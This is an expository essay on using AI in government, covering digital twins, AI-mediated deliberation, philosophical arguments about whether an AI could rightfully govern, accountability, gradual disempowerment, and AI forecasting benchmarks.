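| Sense of understanding | In Anna's case | Can evidence test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what she would say | The system expects her to prefer part-time work to a training course | Yes, by asking her |
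| Responding in a way she finds understanding | Its reply makes her feel that someone has listened | Yes, by having her rate the reply |
| Knowing what would be good for her | It works out that a carer's payment would help her more than a job | Partly, by following her progress, once people agree on what counts as doing well |
| Sharing the experience | It knows what caring for a sick father is like | Not from its words, which it could produce without any experience |

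### Predicting people's answers

The usual way to build a digital twin is to put what is known about a person into a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer as that person would. Testers hold back some of the person's real answers and count how many the twin gets right.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also completed surveys and repeated them two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice. In the original 2024 result, as reported in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the twins matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

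That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared the model with simpler methods.

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin given only demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
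| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer would already score 75% on the scale used for the 2024 headline (59.3 ÷ 79.5). The best twins close about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Twins built only from demographic facts hardly improve on the guess, so a government couldn't build useful ones from census records. It would need long surveys or interviews, though perhaps shorter than two hours, since twins given a random fifth of the transcript still matched 67.1% of answers.

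In five games about sharing and trust, played for real money, the twins' predictions were no closer to people's choices than the average choice of all participants was. The twins also overestimated how much people would favour the option that paid best. A finance minister who used twins to forecast responses to a tax might therefore expect people to be more selfish than they are.

Raw accuracy also depends heavily on the questions. In *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), twins built from a long-running German survey reached 78.8% accuracy. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's answers from before 2023 to predict their later ones. The best twins matched about 54% of the later answers, while a model given no information about the person matched 48%.

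Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or type of household. The twins were least accurate for people who gave rare answers and on subjective questions. In the American study, the twins' opinions also followed their political ideology more closely than real people's did. A twin is therefore most likely to misrepresent someone who is unusual for their group, such as a conservative farmer who wants higher fuel taxes. An audit that compares accuracy only by gender or age would miss these errors.

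### Twins that vote

César Hidalgo's proposal to let digital twins vote, known as augmented democracy, has had a small trial in Brazil. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis (2026), includes this work, done with Hidalgo and a third researcher. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers' choices. The models then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation.

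The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A harder baseline to beat is the "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction.

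The models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But these twins were based on so little information about each person that the twins of two left-wing men of the same age, education and city would have voted identically on everything. All six models were also more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives, and for graduates than for people without a degree.

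Unequal accuracy can reverse a result. Let p be the share of voters who support a proposal, a the share of supporters whose twins vote correctly, and b the same share for opponents. Then

support among the twins = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose 45% of voters want the road, and their AI twins are right about 80% of supporters but only 65% of opponents. The twins of 36% of voters would correctly support the road, and the twins of another 19% would support it by mistake. The road would win with 55% of the vote even though most citizens oppose it. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they would still misjudge opponents more often than supporters.

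Twins look more useful for improving polls. Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues found that the choices of only 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding the predictions of a model trained on that sample raised the share to about 75%.

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes a system much like Hidalgo's, in which citizens could overrule their AI agents on particular bills. At the accuracy of the Brazilian trial, each agent would get two or three votes in every ten wrong, and the citizen would have to read the bills to find out which. The agents would also threaten the secrecy of the vote, as Lavi admits, because an agent good enough to vote on someone's behalf is a detailed record of that person's politics.

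### How well politicians know their voters

Politicians often misjudge what their voters think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 US politicians about opinion in their own districts. Politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so more. One likely reason is that Republican citizens had been contacting legislators more often. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found the same bias in most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. In *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues report that politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, and misjudged even their own party's voters.

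These studies asked politicians to estimate percentages, while most tests of twins count individual answers, so the scores are not comparable. An AI system can probably beat a politician's guess, but so can an opinion poll or simple statistics. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

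Politicians may also ignore better information. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 US legislators data on their constituents' opinions, only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate in estimating those opinions afterwards. But in an earlier experiment in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some legislators survey results from their districts before a budget vote, and those legislators voted more in line with their constituents. Perhaps the New Mexico results had more effect because they concerned a decision the legislators were about to make. An AI adviser that reports public opinion on an upcoming vote may therefore have more effect than a general database.

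### Replies that people find compassionate

AI systems are surprisingly good at making people feel understood. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a human. In one experiment, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a crisis hotline. On a five-point scale, readers rated the AI's replies 0.83 points more compassionate when they didn't know who had written them, and 0.38 points more when they did.

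People can feel differently about a reply depending on whether they are told that a human or an AI wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people who described their own emotional situations. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when the researchers said that a human had written them. Replies also felt less supportive when participants suspected that the human had used AI.

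People also tend to choose a human when they can. In the first three experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a situation and then decided whether to read a human's reply or an AI's. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when student assistants wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 points when the human replies had been picked for their quality.

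A welfare office could probably improve its replies with AI, since a tired official with eighty letters to answer may write worse than any of these people. But the participants rated only a few sentences of comfort, and nothing else depended on the reply. Anna didn't owe the A$6,630 that the Australian government claimed from her, and a sympathetic letter wouldn't have changed that. It might even have made her less likely to appeal. Welfare offices should therefore measure wrong decisions separately from satisfaction.

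### The Habermas Machine

Governments usually have to respond to groups whose members disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that writes a statement such a group can agree on. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who argue under fair conditions can reach agreement.

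1. About five people each write a paragraph in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
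6. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the participants rank those and choose between the old winner and the new one.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. To compare the system with people, the researchers trained some participants as mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

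The process also increased agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the shares for and against, by about eight percentage points. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But opinions also converged when a human mediator wrote the better statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. People who held them made up 29% of each group on average, and by the researchers' measure their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People still moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change.

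The system doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs can end up agreeing on a false statement. It also hasn't been shown to work for a whole town. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that large groups may get short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two further rounds. Residents could check whether each merged statement still included their table's point. This would matter with ordinary language models because their summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, according to research cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026).

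Critics also question whether consensus is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus. A system that searches for whatever most people will endorse may smooth over a conflict the group needed to have. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

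### Why perfect prediction would not settle policy

The Habermas Machine has to include an election because people's preferences alone do not determine what a group should do. Suppose an AI system has perfectly accurate data on how three voters rank three plans: a coastal road (A), an inland road (B) and better buses instead of a road (C).

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
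| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer plan A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so no plan is what the majority wants. If the voters compare two plans first and put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the policy.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can always turn voters' rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting two modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The second is that the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how voters rank those two.

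A government that uses AI to combine preferences must therefore choose a rule, and that choice is political. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and would declare a three-way tie here. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this method readily overrides a minority to please a slight majority, which seems a poor way to find common ground. The experiments with small groups did not show this problem, perhaps because the minority could criticise the first draft. A system that relied only on predicted rankings would lose that protection.

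People's wants can also differ from their needs. Anna has never heard of the carer's payment, so a perfect twin of her would never ask for it. People who have gone without something for years may stop expecting it. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. Yet Sen argued that women there were generally more deprived. An AI system that predicted these answers perfectly and used them to assign doctors would have given priority to the men.

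A system could look at medical records instead, or tell Anna about the payment and ask again. Asking again is safer when there is time, because an AI governor that overrules people for their own good can be badly wrong about them, and people who have learned to expect little may not complain.

### Does governing well require lived experience?

Some philosophers and political theorists would say that an AI system lacks shared experience with the people it serves, and that no amount of data can replace it. Jane Mansbridge made a strong argument for shared experience in a 1999 essay, which concluded, with qualifications, that Black people should represent Black people and women should represent women. Some interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that no party or campaign has yet put them into words. A representative who has lived with a problem can recognise it when it comes up unexpectedly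 in a debate. Language models are likely to be weakest on these needs, because nobody has written about them yet.

India reserved a third of village council leaderships for women and chose the villages at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found in *Women as Policy Makers* (2004) that councils led by women invested more in drinking water, which village women complained about more than men did. The experiment can't show whether this happened because of the leaders' own experience or because village women found it easier to talk to them. An AI system might be as easy to talk to but lack the experience.

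A deeper argument is that an AI system without experiences might weigh suffering unreliably. A minister who has never been in prison has at least been lonely and afraid, and can use those memories to imagine a ten-year sentence. If an AI system has no experiences, as Wenger and colleagues assume, it can rely only on other people's descriptions. It might rank harms correctly for years and then badly misjudge a new case because it has never felt how bad pain is.

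The best reply is that every ruler lacks most of the relevant experiences. A minister, who has often lived comfortably, must decide for people who are disabled, homeless or dying. Patients don't insist that a surgeon has had the same tumour, and good ministers make up for the experience they lack by listening to the people affected. An AI system can take in far more testimony than any minister.

Experience can also mislead. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people feel most for those who are close or similar to them, so empathy is a poor guide to sharing out public money. Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren found in 2015 that people who had overcome a hardship such as unemployment could judge someone failing to cope with it more harshly than people who had never faced it did. For example, a minister who escaped poverty may assume that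 anyone else can do the same.

The case for relying on experience is strongest when a need is new or hard to put into words, and weakest when the facts are well known and the task is to treat a million people alike. A welfare agency could test when experience helps by giving the same families' files to an AI system, ordinary officials and people who have cared for a sick parent. Each would list what the families need, and visits to the families would show which needs each had missed. If the carers kept finding needs that the AI system missed, the agency should employ carers to write its questions and review its decisions.

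## Whether good decisions would give an AI the right to govern

Suppose engineers fixed every fault described so far, so that an AI system awarded road contracts, set benefit rates and wrote tax law better than any politician, and nobody could bribe, flatter or deceive it. Any government should ask for its advice. It is harder to decide whether it should be an AI governor, whose decisions bind people, because a system could rule well without having the right to rule.

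### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, tests the idea with a thought experiment. A society discovers a box of unknown origin that returns policies when people enter goals and limits. In rigorous tests it clearly beats human experts at reaching the goals, and it has made no major errors. Nobody can work out how it reasons, even afterwards. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

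Sætra's case for using it has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its own basic moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what these are.
2. The society should adopt the policies that come out best by this standard.
3. In certain areas, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

If all three premises are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra calls the defence shallow because it leaves out problems such as bias and loss of liberty, and also accepts that the defence fails if the third premise never comes true. People would still set the goals, so the box is closer to an extremely capable civil service than to Plato's philosopher-king.

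Sætra then answers five objections. One comes from Aristotle, who held that people flourish by taking part in politics. Sætra replies that most citizens take little part now, and that debates about basic values would be easier to join than debates about technical policy. This reply is only partly convincing, because ministers know that even voters who ignore politics for four years can help vote a government out.

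The next objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra answers that everyone would be equally free to debate values and equally excluded from making policy, and that this would be more equal than any existing democracy. Citizens could also help to design the system. When people did this for a food donation service, in a project called WeBuildAI, the service became more efficient and people considered it fairer. But that service had one fairly clear purpose, unlike a national budget, which has hundreds of competing ones.

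Some people object that computers should never make decisions that affect human wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would rule out brake assistance in cars. That answers the objection as worded, but a narrower version still applies to laws. Laws need a justification that brake assistance doesn't, because governments can imprison people who want to act differently, while brake assistance helps drivers do what they already want to do.

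Sætra suggests dealing with the box's secrecy by judging it on its results, as politicians judge economists whose methods they can't follow. But nobody sees the results of policies a government didn't choose. If the box raises a tax and unemployment rises by one point, its defenders can say it would otherwise have risen by two, and they would have to rely on the box for that estimate. Sætra also argues that a system is transparent as long as nothing about it is hidden. By that standard, a ministry could be transparent about a decision by publishing billions of numbers, even if people couldn't understand the decision from them.

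The last objection is that nobody would be responsible for the box's decisions. Sætra proposes a human council to oversee it, or legal liability for its makers. The defence also depends on people being able to monitor the box, step in when it fails and keep democratic control of society's values. Sætra thinks no group would have reason to object to the rule of a box with no human makers, but real AI systems have makers, most of whom want to make a profit.

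### When a political choice looks technical

Sætra's defence leaves goals to the citizens and means to the AI, but the two are hard to separate. One of Sætra's examples is the AI Economist, a 2020 system that designed taxes for a simulated economy. Its designers wanted both productivity and equality, but the system needed a single number to maximise, so they multiplied the two. Suppose a finance ministry scores two tax plans the same way.

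| | Average income | Equality (0 to 1) | Income × equality | Income × equality² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | €40,000 | 0.6 | 24,000 | 14,400 |
| Plan B | €50,000 | 0.5 | 25,000 | 12,500 |

Plan B wins under the first formula and plan A under the second, although both formulas reward income and equality. Citizens who voted for "a prosperous and fair society" have not chosen between the formulas. Research cannot settle the choice either. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no established science for deciding what a society should optimise.

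Values laundering means presenting a political choice like this one as a technical result. A minister who prefers plan B can pick the first formula and announce that the AI found plan B optimal. Opponents then seem to be disputing a calculation. Politicians did this with human experts long before AI, for example by letting officials decide what a minute of a driver's time is worth when they compare routes for a road. A language model can make the choice harder to find, because a minister can ask it which plan is best without anyone writing down a formula.

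A ministry can rerun the system with several formulas and publish the point at which the top-ranked option changes. Parliament would then vote on how much income to give up for a given gain in equality. That keeps the decision political, but parliament must then settle far more than a few basic values.

### The duty to use better methods

Supporters of AI rule can turn Sætra's second premise into a moral duty. They can argue that officials owe the public the best decisions they can make with reasonable effort, which requires good methods as well as good intentions. A doctor who guesses carefully still wrongs the patient if a reliable test is available. On this view, if an AI system provably makes better decisions, politicians must use it unless they have an overriding reason not to. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a related principle in *Against Democracy* (2016), that it is presumably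 unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent decisions.

This is a strong argument for consulting an AI adviser but a much weaker one for obeying an AI governor, because the duty applies to how politicians use the power they have and doesn't establish whom citizens should obey. In the same way, the doctor who must use the reliable test still needs the patient's permission to operate.

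The duty also depends on proof that the system makes better decisions. Officials can check whether it predicts floods better than engineers do, but if it recommends closer ties with a hostile neighbour, people may still disagree twenty years later about whether that was wise.

Some people, however, value democracy only because it tends to produce good results, such as peace and respect for rights. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, argues that if an AI system overcame its biases and its vulnerability to hacking, and produced better results than democracy, these people would have to let it rule, not just advise, to be consistent. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a reason to value democracy apart from its results. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra also thinks that supporters of human involvement in politics might need new and stronger arguments.

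### Why knowing best may not be enough

The argument for AI rule is a version of an old argument for epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the old argument in four steps, which need only small changes to fit an AI system:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. The AI system knows these answers and most people do not.
3. Whoever knows the answers should rule.
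4. Therefore the AI system should rule.

Many defenders of democracy deny that political questions have true answers, or that a few people know them better than the rest. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

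A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that political power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. This standard excludes the views of people who are crazy or vicious but includes many views that are simply mistaken. For example, even if one religion is true, its leaders may not rule over unbelievers on that basis, because unbelievers can reasonably doubt it.

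Estlund thinks results matter too. Tossing a coin between two candidates would be fair, yet hardly anyone would accept it in place of an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, and to be the most reliable of the methods acceptable to all qualified points of view. In his view, a more accurate method that is not acceptable in this way gives no one the right to rule.

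In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Democracy may also fail Estlund's own test, because thoughtful people have rejected it since Plato. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* introduces Brennan's alternative argument that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, even if expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to it. If so, a minister's incompetence is a reason to remove the minister, but it doesn't settle whether a person or an AI should take over.

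The magical decision box is a harder case for Estlund's objection than a human expert is, because the society has tested it. After thirty years of correct flood forecasts, a citizen who still denied the box's skill would look unreasonable. But the tests only show that the box reaches the goals people give it. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many different outlooks, citizens have reason to follow different experts, if any, so no expert has authority over everyone. A socialist and a libertarian could trust the same box to design a bridge and still want different boxes to design the tax system. Estlund's objection is therefore strong only where people disagree about the goal.

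### The threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), starts from Estlund but is less concerned with who rules than with whether people can follow how decisions are made. Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Danaher argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, even if every decision is good.

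Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so books may sit next to kitchen goods. This saves space and time, but the workers can't find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists but not how it works. Danaher thinks citizens need to understand more than this when the state can fine or imprison them. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, although they don't need every technical detail.

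European Union law already gives people some protection against purely automated decisions with legal effects. But Danaher doubts that having a person review each decision would achieve much if the reviewer can't follow the system's reasoning. If only specialists can follow it, citizens have to trust them, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. Human reviewers may also become less useful as systems improve, as human partners did in chess. When Danaher was writing, teams of people and computers played the best chess, though top players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds almost nothing.

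Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems. They can catch tax evaders whom officials miss and may be less prejudiced, so governments have to weigh those gains against the loss of understanding. His standard is demanding, and existing governments often fail it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Danaher answers that deferring to experts is a compromise people should escape if they can, and that AI could make it worse.

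Language models can explain a decision in plain words, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so officials have less to check the explanation against.

### The value of ruling oneself

Lechterman considers whether equality could justify democracy even if another ruler would govern better. Giving some people more political power than others suggests that they are wiser or worth more. But an AI system does not live among its subjects or enjoy privileges at their expense, so this argument may not apply to it. The remaining argument appeals to self-determination, since people who live under laws they had no part in making may feel like strangers in their own society, even if the laws serve them well. Lechterman doesn't know how much self-determination matters, and suspects that many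 people would give it up for a large reduction in injustice.

In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Slater (2025) tries to preserve both good decisions and self-rule. Slater begins with a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero to replace elected parliaments with assemblies chosen by lot. Each assembly would have about 300 members and handle one subject, such as farming or tax. Members would serve three years and hear from experts. Guerrero thinks members would be harder to influence with money than career politicians and would make better laws that people actually want.

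Slater argues that if those are the only things that matter, an AI system could do even better. Slater imagines one called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, that tracks public opinion and drafts excellent policies. Politicians start copying its proposals. When one politician ignores its guidance and things go badly, the outraged public votes to let Landru decide everything.

According to Slater, these citizens have lost the chance to authorise the decisions that shape their lives. An employer might feel a similar loss if an assistant ordered office furniture without asking, even if the employer would have chosen the same furniture. Slater would let an AI system or an assembly draft laws and have the public approve them. Approval has to be regular, because one vote every fifty years would not keep a society self-governing. It must also be informed, so the system has to give reasons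 that at least some people can understand and explain to the rest.

This is the most workable of the positions here, because it separates writing a law from giving it force. Its weakness is that a modern state passes far more rules than voters can study, and if voters approve everything put to them, their approval gives the rules very little authority. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* mentions a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to get people into work. Clerks were supposed to check its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. Elected representatives could approve laws on voters' behalf, provided that they have the time and staff to reject or amend drafts, but the AI system would then be an adviser again.

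### Who answers for a decision

Suppose a construction firm loses the contract for the forty-kilometre road and believes the award was wrong. Its options depend on who made the decision.

| | Minister | AI governor |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives reasons? | The minister, in parliament or in court | A named official, who has to check the system's explanation against the file |
| Who hears an appeal? | A court or tribunal | A court or tribunal that can see the model version, instructions and data behind the award |
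| Whom can citizens remove? | The minister, through an election | The politicians who put the system in charge or kept it there |

The right-hand column describes what a government would have to build itself, since the software provides none of it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. They argue that ethics sinks are avoidable because they result from choices about how to design the technology and the institution, so the people who make those choices can be at fault.

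Schmitz and Bryson also argue that a person has to be answerable, because penalties influence officials but not software. One reply is that accountability exists to prevent mistakes, and that developers can correct an AI system after an error more reliably than voters can correct a politician. But that only works if somebody is willing to admit the error, and Robodebt's managers kept their software running for years when they could have corrected it at any time.

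An appeal also has to go to someone who can disagree. If the tribunal puts the firm's complaint to another copy of the same model, it will probably get the same answer. US agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that each government AI system have a file recording its purpose, test results and versions, and that an agency need a new legal procedure whenever an update effectively changes the rule it applies. If a bid that would have won in February loses after the ministry updates its model in March, the firm could argue that the ministry changed the criteria without telling anyone.

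It may not always be possible to explain a single decision fully. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) suggests publishing stable principles for what the system will and won't do, sending short letters with reasons when the stakes are high, and guaranteeing that decisions can be reviewed. These measures are meant to help people recognise an authority as rightful. Abiri calls this public belief "legitimacy", and researchers can measure it, whereas Estlund and Danaher ask whether the belief would be justified.

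### Whether people accept decisions made by AI

Starke and Lünich (2020) tested this belief in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*. The 572 participants read that EU politicians, an AI system, or both together made policy decisions. They rated politicians alone highest for giving citizens a say. They rated politicians with AI about as well as politicians alone on the quality of the process and of the results, but tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. Adding AI to politicians therefore did not greatly lower these last two ratings, though it may have lowered them slightly. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each group had about 190 people, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

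Other experiments suggest that procedure can partly close the gap. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that a hearing and an understandable decision made AI judges seem fairer. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen presented people in the Netherlands with two cases, a refused visa and a suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effect differed between the two cases.

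Giving people even a little control over an algorithm can make them much more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts of students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an algorithm. Of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 47% used it, compared with about 70% of those who could adjust each forecast slightly. These people were using the algorithm rather than being subject to its decisions, so a ministry can't assume that a token right of appeal would have the same effect on citizens.

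Voting can also change how people behave under a rule. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had groups play a game that rewarded cheating and let them vote on a rule to discourage it. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes or impose an outcome. People cooperated more under the rule when it was chosen by vote than when the computer imposed it, even among people who had voted the same way. If this holds for real laws, an AI governor would have to choose better rules than a parliament to get equally good results. But the computer chose at random, and people might respond differently to a system they know to be wise.

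Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found across many experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depended mostly on whether they liked the outcome, and less on how the decision was made. An AI governor might therefore be popular while the economy grew and lose support in the first recession. Even lasting acceptance would not settle Estlund's question, since people have accepted kings and dictators.

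### Taking power back

A society that regrets electing a politician can choose another in a few years, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it may not be able to reverse its reliance on AI so easily. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got its income from automated firms and used AI for its administration would need its citizens much less. Elections might continue but have less and less effect, even if no one had seized power.

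Practical skill would also disappear. If a ministry stops hiring procurement officials and 7% of them leave each year, 48% remain after ten years and 23% after twenty. By then the law might still allow people to take over, but few would know how to run a large tender. Schmitz and Bryson add that a provider could hold a government to ransom if the government can't do without its system.

There are good replies to this. Pensioners supply few workers and no soldiers, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Spain and Portugal returned to democracy in the 1970s after decades of dictatorship, and their citizens learned to govern themselves again fairly quickly. An AI system as good as the magical decision box could also train humans to replace it if voters asked it to.

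But pensioners' votes count because officials, police and soldiers act on election results, and AI could take over their jobs. Spain and Portugal also still had human civil servants to run their ministries. The third reply works only while the system is trustworthy, and people would most need to take power back if it no longer was.

The backup Sætra demands should therefore include people as well as machines. A ministry could have human officials award a random tenth of its contracts so that they can still do the job. If those contracts cost 5% more, the ministry would spend about 0.5% more on contracts overall. Parliament could also make the system's powers expire every five years unless members vote to renew them.

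## How AI advice performs in tests, and what a human decision-maker adds

A parliament that votes every five years on whether to renew an AI system's powers needs to know how well the system performs when nobody is trying to corrupt it. Researchers know a fair amount about how well AI forecasts, less about how it behaves in a crisis, and very little about the quality of its policy recommendations.

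### Forecasting political and economic events

Many political decisions depend on forecasts, such as whether inflation will fall or a ceasefire will hold. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of holding scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it holds and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it fails. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

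ForecastBench continuously tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest, called market questions, come from platforms where people bet on or predict events. Superforecasters still led AI models from October 2025 by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

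By July 2026 the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

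The human side of this comparison is out of date. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial reason to object, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. The institute itself warns that its estimate is becoming less reliable, and it planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

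Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. A minister could do about as well by looking up the price. AI forecasts would be more valuable where no market exists, such as on whether a construction firm will finish a road on time, but ForecastBench can't show how accurate they are on those questions.

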